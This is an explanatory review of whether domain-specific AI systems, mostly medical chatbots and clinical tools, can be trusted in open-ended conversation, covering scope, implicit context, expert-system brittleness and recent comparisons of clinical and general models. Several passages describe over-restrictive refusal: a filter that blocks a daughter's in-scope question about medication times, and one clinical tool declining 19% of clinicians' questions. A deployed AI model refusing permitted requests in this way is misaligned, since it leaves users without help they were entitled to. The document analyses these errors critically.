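# Whether domain-specific AI systems can be trusted in open-ended everyday use

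## Domain-specific systems, scope and implicit context

A domain-specific AI system is one built, adapted or licensed for a single field or task. Medicine has many, including software that reads chest X-rays, symptom checkers, appointment assistants, and products that answer medical questions, such as OpenEvidence for clinicians and ChatGPT Health for the public. Banks, law firms and shops use others. The term doesn't specify how the software works. A domain-specific system may consist of a few hundred hand-written rules, or it may contain a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing fragment by fragment, which can produce some answer to almost any question. A general-purpose model is a language model that developers train on text of every kind and offer for any use.

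Domain-specific systems run into difficulty when people talk to them freely. Open-ended dialogue is a conversation of several turns in which the user may raise anything, in any words. A text box or microphone allows surprises that a form with tick boxes would mostly prevent. People drift off the subject, leave out what seems obvious to them and mention important things in passing. Whether a domain-specific system can cope with this depends a good deal on how it was restricted to its domain.

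### How a system becomes domain-specific

The oldest method is to write the behaviour by hand, as developers did for the expert systems of the 1980s and the early health chatbots. A developer writes menus, or a list of keywords with a prepared reply for each, and the program matches the user's words against the list. According to *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a review of chatbots for depression and anxiety, the developer keeps control over the content of the replies, but the matching often fails on unusual or ambiguous messages. For example, a list that contains "anxious" and "worried" may have no entry for "my stomach's in knots", or the program may wrongly match the phrase to a page on indigestion.

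*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* classes designs that combine scripts with a language model as hybrid. Woebot Health, the maker of an early therapy chatbot, described one version. A language model sorted the user's message into one of a fixed set of categories, and the software then replied only with text that a person had written. A sorting error could still give the user a well-written reply meant for a different problem. The Woebot app closed in 2025, which *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* takes as a sign of the wider move from scripts to generated text.

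Developers can also specialise a model through training. One way is to train it from scratch on text from a single field. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) did this in *BioMedLM*, using abstracts and articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Even the model's stock of word-fragments came from PubMed, so "thrombin" stays whole, whereas GPT-2, an older general model, splits it into "th", "rom" and "bin". The case for this approach goes back to *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020), which challenged the assumption that more text always helps, whatever its subject. The alternative is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on material from one field. Google's developers made MedGemma 1.5 this way, by training Gemma 3, a general model, on medical text and images. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026)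 warns that the model still needs clinical fine-tuning before deployment. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) calls the choice between the two routes a central debate in biomedical language processing. That debate is about how well models process biomedical text. For conversation with the public, it may matter more that journal articles often use phrases like "reduced level of consciousness" but rarely use everyday ones like "she's gone quiet".

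Finally, a developer can restrict a general-purpose model to one domain with instructions, retrieval and filters. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual instructions, which the developer places before every conversation. They give the model a role, lists of requests to accept and refuse, rules for resisting manipulation, a fallback reply and some examples. Developers often add retrieval, in which software fetches documents, such as a hospital's own leaflets, for the model to base its answer on. Filters are separate programs that check the user's message before it reaches the model or the reply before it reaches the user. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) treats these as layers that each fail in their own way. A filter may let through a message it should have stopped, retrieval may fetch the wrong leaflet, and the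 user interface may hide the reply's uncertainty.

*Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to add a field's knowledge to a general model: supplying it when the model answers a question, training the model on it, attaching small extra modules, and writing better prompts. Developers can combine these methods, so a product labelled "medical AI" may use any one or several of them.

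### Narrow training and narrow remit

A system can be narrow in its training or in its remit. Narrow training means that a system's knowledge and language ability come mainly from one field. BioMedLM is a clear case, and a purely hand-written chatbot is similar because it contains only what its developers wrote. Narrow remit means that a broadly capable model is allowed to handle only one field or task. For example, a clinic's booking assistant may run on a model whose training covered cookery, tax and the idioms of several languages, but have instructions to talk only about appointments.

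Fine-tuned models such as MedGemma fall between the two. Their command of language comes from the underlying general model, and the extra training changes what they do well without blocking other subjects. Preventing such a model from answering questions about divorce law, for example, requires instructions or filters.

A system with narrow training may lack the necessary understanding, in which case no instruction will supply it. A system restricted to a narrow task may well have that understanding, but the restriction might fail when a user changes the subject or pushes against it, and it might also stop the system from saying things it should. For example, a human receptionist told to discuss only appointments would still react to a caller who was slurring his words, but a model given the same instruction might not.

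Evidence about one sort of system therefore transfers poorly to the other. If a small model trained on journal articles misreads everyday speech, that is little evidence about how a confined general-purpose model will perform. Fluent conversation from the confined model does not show that narrow training works either, because that fluency came from broad training.

### Scope and its two errors

A system's scope is the set of requests that its developer or a regulator says it should handle. The system should decline out-of-scope requests or refer them elsewhere. Zhou gives the example of an assistant inside software for running clinical trials. The assistant is meant to answer questions about configuring the software, but a user asks it for a diagnosis. According to Zhou, an answer could breach regulatory limits or professional norms even if it were medically correct, so the designer should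 plan for a refusal, a safe redirection or some alternative that policy allows.

The opposite error is a false refusal, in which the system declines a request within its scope. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which concerns a filter for out-of-scope requests, treats both errors as possible sources of harm and adds that false refusals may affect some groups of users more than others. One possible reason is that a filter tuned on polished English will probably reject more in-scope requests from people who write differently. Lei and colleagues use the term "operational safety" for the ability to refuse out-of-scope requests while still helping with in-scope ones.

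### What users leave unsaid

Implicit context consists of facts that change the right answer but do not appear in the request. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What should I take for a headache?" The wording is clear, but the answer changes if the person is pregnant, takes a blood thinner, has liver disease or has other symptoms that point to something serious. The paper distinguishes this problem from unclear wording, gaps in medical knowledge and doubt about what the user wants. Rephrasing can fix the wording and retrieval can fill a gap in knowledge, but neither can reveal an allergy that the patient has not disclosed. Unless a connected health record contains the fact, somebody has to ask for it. A clarifying question is one the system asks to obtain missing facts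 before it answers.

Some of what a request omits lies earlier in the conversation. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) classify the ways doctors abbreviate during a conversation. A pronoun may refer to a particular thing ("Is it still high?"), or a phrase such as "given all this" may refer to the whole clinical picture. Doctors also drop words. After "What was her potassium on Monday?" a doctor may say only "And today?" In principle, a listener can recover everything omitted in these ways, because it is in the record of the dialogue.

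A domain-specific assistant usually lacks information about the user's physical situation. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa et al., 2026) describes a patient who is dressing a wound with a voice assistant's help, holds something up and asks, "Is this the tape?" The assistant has the full procedure and the list of supplies, but it cannot see. The answers to questions like this depend on the state of the wound, objects in the room or what the patient has already done. The paper gives four possible replies. The assistant can answer if it can establish what the object is. Otherwise, it can describe the tape so that the patient can check, ask what the label says, or admit that it cannot tell. The best reply depends partly on what the patient is able to judge.

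A question can also carry a false assumption. *MedRedFlag* (2026) uses the linguistic term "presupposition" for a claim that the patient takes to be true when asking a question. "How long should I keep ice on the burn?" presupposes that ice is an appropriate treatment for a burn, and a reply that gives only a number of minutes confirms the mistake.

Facts are hardest to obtain when the user does not see their importance. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, observes that patients leave details out partly because they do not know which ones matter. In one pattern it describes, a person asks how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentions that a clinician had called it genetic and unchangeable. The opening message gives no sign that this detail is missing, so a system needs to know enough about the subject, and about how people discuss it, to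 ask the right question unprompted.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a family uses a medication-reminder assistant for an elderly woman. It stores her tablet schedule, and its stated scope is to issue reminders, record doses and answer questions about times. Around noon her daughter types, "I gave Mum her evening tablets this morning and she's gone quiet. When is the next dose?"

She asks for a time, and the schedule contains one: 8 p.m.

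Her message also implies that Mum took the tablets at the wrong time of day. Mum may have taken her morning tablets as well, putting the two sets close together, or she may have missed them. Her behaviour has changed, and the daughter's "and" places this change after the tablets and may mean that they caused it. The daughter doesn't specify which tablets she means by "the next dose", and she assumes that the schedule still applies. Mum could be sulking, dozing or impossible to wake.

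Noticing the danger takes some knowledge of pharmacology. Evening tablets can include sedating ones, and some combinations are worse than either drug alone. It also takes an ordinary understanding of people. "Gone quiet" can mean that someone has taken offence, but a worried relative might also say it about a person who is losing consciousness. Choosing between those readings requires considering who is speaking, what has just happened and why she put the remark next to a question about tablets. A drug database doesn't contain that understanding of people, but a neighbour with no medical training would probably be uneasy at once.

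A good reply would first ask whether Mum wakes and is breathing normally, and tell the daughter to call an ambulance if not. It would also tell her to give Mum nothing more for now and, if Mum wakes, to ring a pharmacist or doctor straight away with the packets in her hand.

Suppose instead that the assistant replies "8 p.m." This answer is within scope, because the request was of a permitted type, but it is wrong. If the daughter follows it, Mum gets a second set of evening tablets on the same day. A tester who compared the reply with the schedule would still mark it correct.

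Suppose the reminder service responds to the remark about Mum's quietness by explaining that drowsiness is common with such tablets and wears off. It should have made a referral instead, because nobody tested or approved it to judge symptoms. Answering was a mistake even if Mum later wakes up cheerful.

Or suppose a filter detects a symptom, blocks the message and replies that the service can help only with medication times. This is a false refusal, because the daughter did ask about a medication time. A proper referral would also withhold the 8 p.m. answer, but it would tell her what to do instead.

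A stricter filter does not solve the problem. The next day the daughter may write, "Mum had everything on time and she's having a quiet afternoon. When is the next dose?", and this time 8 p.m. is the right answer. A filter strict enough to stop every mention of quietness would block this message too. The two messages share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a scope defined as a list of topics cannot separate them.

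The likely error depends on how the developer narrowed the assistant. A keyword program would find "next dose" and print the time. A model trained only on journal articles might connect the tablets with sedation but miss the idiom. A general-purpose model restricted to discussing times has a better chance of recognizing the hint, but its instructions may keep the warning out of the reply. If the daughter had never mentioned that Mum was quiet, all three would have had to ask how she was.

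### Justified trust and the kinds of evidence

Justified trust is reliance backed by evidence from the same users, tasks and safeguards as the intended use. Under this deliberately strict standard, good results from nurses using software beside a supervising doctor do not justify a daughter's reliance on the same software when she is alone at home. Zhou similarly concludes from experience with medical devices that test material should reflect the tasks and people a feature will serve.

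A few terms recur in the evidence. A vignette is a short written patient case that researchers use as a test item. Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is advising more. For example, if a user's mother cannot be roused, advising the user to wait until evening is under-triage. If she is taking her usual nap, advising the user to call an ambulance is over-triage.

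| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Whether there is a reason in principle why competence in one field should fall short in conversation | How often real users run into the limit |
| Specialised and general models compared on the same questions | Which gives better answers when the question is complete | What happens when it is not |
| Experiments on unstated context | How answers change when facts are missing or arrive over several turns, and whether the system asks for them | Whether simulated users behave like real ones |
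| Tests of scope | How often a system accepts what it should refuse, and the reverse | How much harm follows from each error |
| Vignettes | Whether the advice has the right urgency, given the facts | Which facts people would have supplied, and what they would do next |
| Randomised studies with the public | Whether people decide better with the system than without it | Rare harms, and habits that form over months |
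| Observation in clinics | How the system performs with real patients and staff | How it would perform without the supervision |
| Usage and incident records | What people really ask, and which harms people report | How common the harms are, and often what caused them |

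## Theory: does safe conversation in one field need general understanding?

The argument that a domain-specific system needs knowledge from beyond its domain is much older than language models. Its parts come from machine translation, the philosophy of language, psychology and research on expert systems, and most of their authors had other purposes in mind. Assembled, it has three premises:

1. Everyday users do not confine what they say to the system's field.
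2. Facts from outside the field can change the right answer inside it.
3. Noticing such facts takes knowledge from outside the field.

If all three hold, a system with knowledge of only its own field will sometimes be wrong without noticing. Here, a system notices a fact if the fact changes what the system does, for example by making it ask a question, add a warning or send the user to a person. This need not involve anything mental. The argument can show that a risk exists but not that the risk is large, because the conclusion would be true even of a system that failed once in a million conversations.

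### Brittle experts

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the best-known example of a fact from outside a field changing an answer within it. McCarthy had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958. His example was MYCIN, an expert system (a program that holds a specialist's knowledge, often as if-then rules) that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about the patient, the suspected organisms, the symptoms and the laboratory results, and recommended antibiotics. When people used it as intended, it outscored medical students, interns and practising physicians and matched experts in bacterial disease.

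If a physician told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. As McCarthy explained, the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the damaged intestines would keep losing fluid and the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. MYCIN had applied its rules correctly. Those rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. They had no term for death, and the program did not predict the effects of treatment, so it could not take the patient's likely death into account.

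The cholera case shows that a narrow program can fail silently, but it is weaker evidence that the remedy is general understanding. Intestinal infections lay outside MYCIN's field, and the knowledge it lacked, that cholera kills through loss of fluid, is medical knowledge that a broader medical program could contain. Another of McCarthy's examples better supports the need for general understanding. A patient may refuse a bad-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him that he needs it, so a prescription can be right for the infection and still useless to him for reasons outside bacteriology.

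McCarthy called programs like MYCIN "brittle", and the word stuck. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes how an expert system performs well within its area of knowledge but becomes incompetent as soon as it goes outside it. People's performance declines more gradually because they can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, then a comparison with leaks in water pipes, and finally try switching the device off and on or hitting it. A program for diagnosing skin disease has no general knowledge to fall back on, so it might diagnose measles when given a description of an old car with red spots on its paintwork.

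Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, gave an example closer to conversation. A medical expert enters a rule that tells a program to conclude that a patient has x if a doctor asks "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes. The rule works in many cases but fails if the patient misheard the question, misremembers, or is lying because x is embarrassing. Human readers can think of these exceptions because they know about interviews, memory and shame. The program has only the rule, which would run the same way if someone replaced each of its terms with a code such as F083. As a remedy, the paper proposed Cyc, a vast hand-built store of everyday knowledge from which a program could work out the exceptions.

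None of this is field data. The spotted car is hypothetical, and Lenat had a stake in the answer because he was building Cyc at the time. Lenat and Feigenbaum also conceded that they had less hard evidence for the value of breadth than for their other main claim, that competence comes mainly from specialised knowledge. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough for competence at many useful narrow tasks, but that a writer can assume readers share hundreds of thousands of facts about the world, perhaps a few million.

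### What speakers leave to the hearer

The clearest argument that noticing takes outside knowledge comes from Bar-Hillel (1960), *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. He imagined a short passage in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Grammar does not settle which is meant, and Bar-Hillel argued that more surrounding text would not settle it either. Readers choose at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Giving a machine that sort of knowledge would require a universal encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel dismissed this idea as chimerical, adding that people can infer endlessly many further facts from the ones they have stored.

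Bar-Hillel was wrong to claim that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen". A current language model will normally choose "playpen", although the sentence is so famous that the model's training data may have included discussions of it. His explanation of the difficulty has held up better. Choosing correctly takes knowledge that must come from somewhere other than a specialist dictionary.

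Understanding a remark takes more than choosing the right sense of each word. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, uses the term conversational implicature for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In one of his examples, a driver standing beside his car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver takes him to mean that too. To work out an implicature, the hearer needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, the context, and other background knowledge, and both sides must be able to assume that the other has all of this. A program that parsed the passer-by's sentence perfectly but had no information about what garages sell could not infer that the driver might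 get petrol there. The daughter in the medication-reminder example also relies on implicature when she mentions her mother's quietness just before asking about the next dose.

Telling users to say exactly what they mean is unlikely to help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that people process implicatures all the time, mostly without being aware of it.

Grice's account covers only what a speaker intends to get across, and people do not hint at facts whose importance they haven't grasped. McCarthy described a convention that governs many omissions, under which speakers may leave out what is normal but should mention what is unusual and relevant. A customer who orders a bird cage need not mention that the bird can fly, and may refuse to pay if the cage arrives without a top. If the bird is a penguin, the customer has to say so or pay for the top. The convention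 works if the customer knows which facts will look unusual to the builder, and patients often lack that knowledge about their own medical histories.

Users as well as systems can miss mistakes of this kind, and *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) helps explain why. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and take themselves to share. People keep adding to it in conversation through grounding, in which they establish that each has understood the other well enough for the purpose at hand. They look for positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of a complaint. One of the most common kinds is a fitting next turn. For example, someone who gets a suitable answer to a question concludes that the other person understood it. Clark and Brennan distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by it.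 Software can often produce a suitable answer from the words alone. The user then has what would be good evidence of understanding between two people, and no reason to explain further. Clark and Brennan were writing about human conversation, so applying their account to software is an inference.

### Ways to manage without it

Engineers reasonably reply that narrow programs work. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that an expert system often succeeds because of its narrow focus, and thought it more productive to ask how well a program does on a specific set of tasks than to compare its breadth with a human expert's. McCarthy himself told an audience that the need for common sense is not a truism, and that many useful programs do without it. The practical problem is how to keep such programs away from situations they can't handle.

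One solution is to serve only people whose language is already restricted. A sublanguage is the restricted form of a language that specialists use for a particular purpose, with a limited vocabulary, set patterns and, for most words, a single meaning. Weather bulletins and laboratory reports are examples. The premise that users stray doesn't apply to a system for such texts. The system also needs less outside knowledge, since "front" means only one thing in a weather bulletin. Bar-Hillel was willing to accept that sentences like the one about the pen are infrequent in certain scientific texts. He worried that glossaries made for one field were too effective. If a Russian word nearly always has the same English equivalent in chemistry papers, the glossary will also supply that equivalent in the exceptional paper where it is wrong. The resulting sentence will still make sense, so a human editor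 will have no reason to doubt it. Systems built for sublanguages therefore work for many documents but make some errors that are hard to find. The public can't use them, and they may not suit specialists in conversation either, if Du and colleagues' catalogue of doctors' abbreviations is a guide.

Another solution is to have the program control the conversation. A slot-filling system works from a form with blanks, or slots, and asks for whatever is missing. GUS, a 1977 travel-booking program, is the classic example. For a flight, the slots might be the destination, date and time. MYCIN's designers controlled the dialogue in a similar way. According to McCarthy, the program printed whole sentences, but the physician typed only single words or standard phrases.

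Menus and buttons prevent users from straying. Slot-filling with free text does not, because the program takes what fits the slot and discards the rest. A booking program may extract only "Tuesday" from "Tuesday, if the chest pain's gone by then". With either design, outside facts can still change the answer. If a form has no box for chest pain, a patient who has it cannot report it there.

A careful form does better than this suggests, because its designer can build general understanding into the questions. If the designer foresees that pregnancy will change the advice, they can add a question about it, and the program needs no information about why it matters. This is probably the best answer to the claim that noticing takes outside knowledge, since the designer can supply that knowledge in advance. The answer works only for facts the designer foresaw, and it doesn't solve the problem with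 the interview rule, because the patient may still fill in the box wrongly. Each foreseen fact also adds a question, so a form that covered everything would be too long to finish. Users also cannot ask a question that isn't on the form.

A designer can also accept that users stray but deny that the system has to understand what they say when they do. Under refusal by default, the system answers only what it recognises and declines the rest. Doctors came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and McCarthy reported that the program responded to new bacteria with "unrecognized response", which was the safe outcome. MYCIN did not refuse the cholera case, because it had an entry for the bacterium and a drug to match. Refusal by default can therefore catch unfamiliar words, but it misses familiar words with implications that the program doesn't represent,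 and it can't detect facts that the user leaves out.

Declining these messages also turns away users who could have been answered safely, because people often mention irrelevant things. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 messages contain something from outside the field, and that it changes the right answer in one of those 30. A system that declines all 30 protects one user and turns away 29 unnecessarily. To identify that one message, the system would need the outside knowledge that refusal was supposed to replace. A system that refused everything would never give a wrong answer, so the argument applies only to systems that must also be useful.

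The last defence is a person who screens the requests. MYCIN relied on one. McCarthy said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was "not clear" whether the program needed any of its own. A physician given the cholera recommendation would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. This defence works against two premises at once, because the system receives only requests that someone has put into its terms, and a person notices what the program misses. But that person has to understand what the program can't do, and some experts McCarthy consulted thought MYCIN was nowhere near ready for ordinary practice because it didn't indicate its limits.

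A member of McCarthy's audience suggested a rule of thumb that at least two of the program, the physician and the patient need common sense if the patient is to be safe. In everyday use there is no physician, so if the program lacks common sense, only the patient is left, and by this rule that isn't enough. Keeping the physician requires skilled time on every request and gives up much of the appeal of software that anyone can consult at any time.

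### What language models change

For most of this history, AI systems had little general knowledge. In *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), McCarthy wrote that until programs had some, a human would have to judge whether a program was usable in a given situation. General-purpose models now learn from their training text much of what the Cyc team set out to enter by hand. A broad model with a narrow remit, such as the clinic's booking assistant, may therefore have the general knowledge it needs to notice when a situation falls outside that remit. If so, the original conclusion no longer applies to it, because that conclusion was about systems with knowledge of only one field.

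Having the knowledge doesn't ensure that a model uses it at the right moment. McCarthy distinguished common-sense knowledge from common-sense reasoning. Deduction in mathematical logic is monotonic, meaning that new assumptions can add conclusions but never remove them. In everyday reasoning, including dialogue, new information can also overturn earlier conclusions. If a colleague has a car, it makes sense to ask her for a lift. If the car turns out to be in for repair, it no longer does, but if the car will be ready in half an hour, it does again. None of these facts contradicts the others, yet the sensible conclusion changes twice. Similarly, if a patient first mentions a blood thinner in her sixth message, the advice she got after her first may no longer hold. A model trained thoroughly on blood thinners could still fail to revise that advice.

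Breadth also removes a restriction that was built into narrow programs. MYCIN couldn't give legal advice because it contained no law, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has to keep it within scope with instructions, filters or both, without suppressing the outside knowledge that made the broad model attractive. For example, the booking assistant should use what it has learned about chest pain to interrupt the booking and send the caller to urgent help, but it shouldn't offer a diagnosis.

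Suppose a small classifier, trained only to sort messages into permitted and forbidden topics, screens every message before the general-purpose model receives it. Blocked messages never reach the model, so for those messages the three-premise argument applies to the classifier, however capable the model is.

Fluency may also cause problems. According to Clark and Brennan, people take a fitting reply as evidence of understanding. Language models produce fitting replies to almost anything, so people may think they understand more than they do. People may also say more, and raise a wider range of topics, when a program converses well. Both effects are plausible, but theory can't establish how large they are.

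### Predictions that experiments can test

If a system needs knowledge from outside its field to notice that a stray fact matters, the wording of a question should affect narrow and broad systems differently. An experimenter could write each case twice, once complete and in the field's own terms, and once in everyday language with a stray fact that changes the answer. Narrowly trained systems should do comparatively well on the first version, but their performance should drop more than that of broad systems on the second. If it doesn't, either the premise is wrong or text from a single field contains more general knowledge than it appears to.

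When a broad model misses an implied fact, it could lack the relevant knowledge or fail to apply it. The experimenter can test this by stating the fact outright and asking again. If the model then answers correctly, it had the knowledge, and further training on medical text is unlikely to fix the problem. When the user omits a fact altogether, the experimenter can instead measure how often the system asks for it. Everyday reasoning is also nonmonotonic, meaning that new facts can overturn earlier conclusions, so a third test could compare the model's final advice when it gets the same facts in one message and when it gets them over several turns. The advice should be the same.

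Tighter restrictions should reduce out-of-scope answers but increase false refusals and missed warnings. A method that reduced all three would be evidence against the idea that developers must trade one error for another, but it would probably have to draw on knowledge from outside the field.

The rule about the three actors implies that the same software should perform better with clinicians than with members of the public using it alone. The gap should be widest when the decisive fact comes from outside the field.

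Laboratory experiments can't determine how often outside facts change the right answer in real conversations. Researchers need records of actual use to estimate that. Bar-Hillel likewise admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his turned up in real documents. If outside facts almost never change the right answer, the argument could be sound and still give a developer little to worry about.

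## Specialised and general models compared on the same questions

Most comparisons of specialised and general models use complete questions written in the field's own terms. These should be the easiest test for a domain-specific system, because answering them takes the least outside knowledge. Some researchers compare finished products, such as OpenEvidence and GPT-5.2. Their results can help a hospital choose a product, but they seldom show why one did better, because the products differ in many ways. Other researchers compare a general model with a version of it given further medical training, which comes closer to isolating the effect of that training.

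### Two clinical tools against three general models

The product comparison that caused the most argument began as a 2025 preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, in which Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues questioned the common claim that clinical assistants are safer or more reliable than general-purpose models. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026 as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, with newer models and an additional test.

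The researchers, from NYU Langone Health, tested two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general-purpose models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search switched on. Each system answered 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public set in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physicians' criteria for marking the replies. The researchers used only single-message HealthBench prompts and had three general-purpose models mark the replies by majority vote.

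The additional test used 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT during routine care. It also added a free competitor, the AI Overview shown with Google's search results. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without being told which system had written them. Three of them rated each answer, so six systems and 100 questions produced 1,800 annotations. For each annotation, the clinician scored the answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and flagged any harmful or invented content.

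The clinical tools came out behind the general models on all three tests. The journal's published *Peer Review File* gives these results for the clinicians' questions:

| System | Average score (1 to 4) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

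The three general models did not differ significantly from one another. Neither did the three systems below them, which were the two clinical tools and a free feature of a search engine. But all six systems averaged above 3, and the researchers counted a mark of 3 or 4 as acceptable. The lowest general model averaged 0.28 of a point more than the higher-scoring clinical tool.

All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, although they often disagreed about individual answers. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Most disagreements were by a single mark, so the averages deserve more confidence than any one rating. No system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others, but with only 100 questions, the study could easily have missed a difference in rare harms.

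OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84, which the researchers took to mean that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The clinicians' written comments make that doubtful, because many of them were about missing content. When the researchers sorted comments on low-scoring answers by type of error, 13 of those about OpenEvidence concerned disorganised writing, 15 concerned incomplete clinical content and 12 concerned missing safety-critical information. Only four comments about GPT-5.2 concerned missing safety information. Comments were optional, so these counts are not error rates.

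UpToDate's refusals are also hard to interpret. Refusing may be safer than giving a wrong answer that a clinician might act on, since the clinician can still look elsewhere. But the questions came from working clinicians, the product's intended users, and the percentage does not show how many of the refused questions it should have answered.

### The dispute over the method

A peer reviewer of the first version objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, and that OpenAI models were both the only marker and among the top performers. The researchers replaced the single marker with the panel of three. This reduced the influence of any one company, but the panel consisted of the same three general models being compared. After a second round of review, the researchers agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

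The reviewer also raised contamination, the presence of test questions and answers in a model's training data. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, so any of the systems could have been trained on them. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) quotes Daniel Nadler, the head of OpenEvidence, complaining that the study compared models trained on the test answers with one whose makers had chosen to keep them out. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, points out that OpenEvidence had itself earlier announced a perfect score on the US licensing examination, which is also public. Contamination cannot explain the result on the NYU clinicians' questions, which had never been public.

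Another objection was that the researchers accessed the two kinds of model differently. They sent questions to the general models through an API, an interface that lets one program query another directly. The clinical tools had no public API, so someone typed each question into a web page and copied the reply. A web page can add hidden instructions, shorten answers or impose its own format. The researchers conceded that this might have affected the results but said they had no alternative. When the reviewer suggested matching the answers for length and format, they declined, because layout and wordiness are part of what a clinician gets from a product. That is a fair reply if the aim is to compare products, but it doesn't help determine whether the model inside OpenEvidence has worse medical knowledge than GPT-5.2.

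The general models also had the advantage of being tested later on the two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench. The researchers queried them in February 2026, but some of the clinical tools' answers dated from between September and November 2025. For the clinicians' questions, the researchers queried every system in February 2026.

The hardest objection to answer is that clinicians had originally put those questions to a version of GPT, and people learn what a tool is good at and use it for that. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, interviewed Adam Rodman, a physician who uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If doctors at NYU Langone divide their work similarly, the 100 questions contain too few of the look-ups that OpenEvidence handles best. Outsiders cannot check this because the researchers published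 their marking scheme and some sample questions, but not the full set.

Both vendors rejected the findings. Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors demanding a retraction and a public apology. It also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for API access to power a competing product and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company declined. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that his team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. Neither Rodman nor the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi took part in the study, and both found the test with real questions its most compelling part. Ghassemi added that general models write more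 fluently, which may have helped them with the raters.

Even if every rating was fair, the study is weak evidence about narrow training. Another peer reviewer pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are themselves built on large language models and take questions from every branch of medicine. How much of their ability comes from broad training is not public, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not say with confidence why the tools did worse. The study also did not compare systems with and without retrieval, because the general models could search the web. When revising the paper, the researchers removed a prediction that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models might become artificial, and limited their conclusion about the benefits of scale to "particular tasks".

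### Two comparisons that favoured the clinical tools

According to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the NYU paper came out. Their preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), appeared less than two weeks later. It used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. Practising US physicians, matched to the questions by specialty, saw two unlabelled answers side by side and, on each of five measures, chose the better one or called it a tie. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again with web search.

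The main outcome was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A system that wins as often as it loses scores zero. The results for accuracy, with the answers shown as plain text, were:

| System | Win difference for accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

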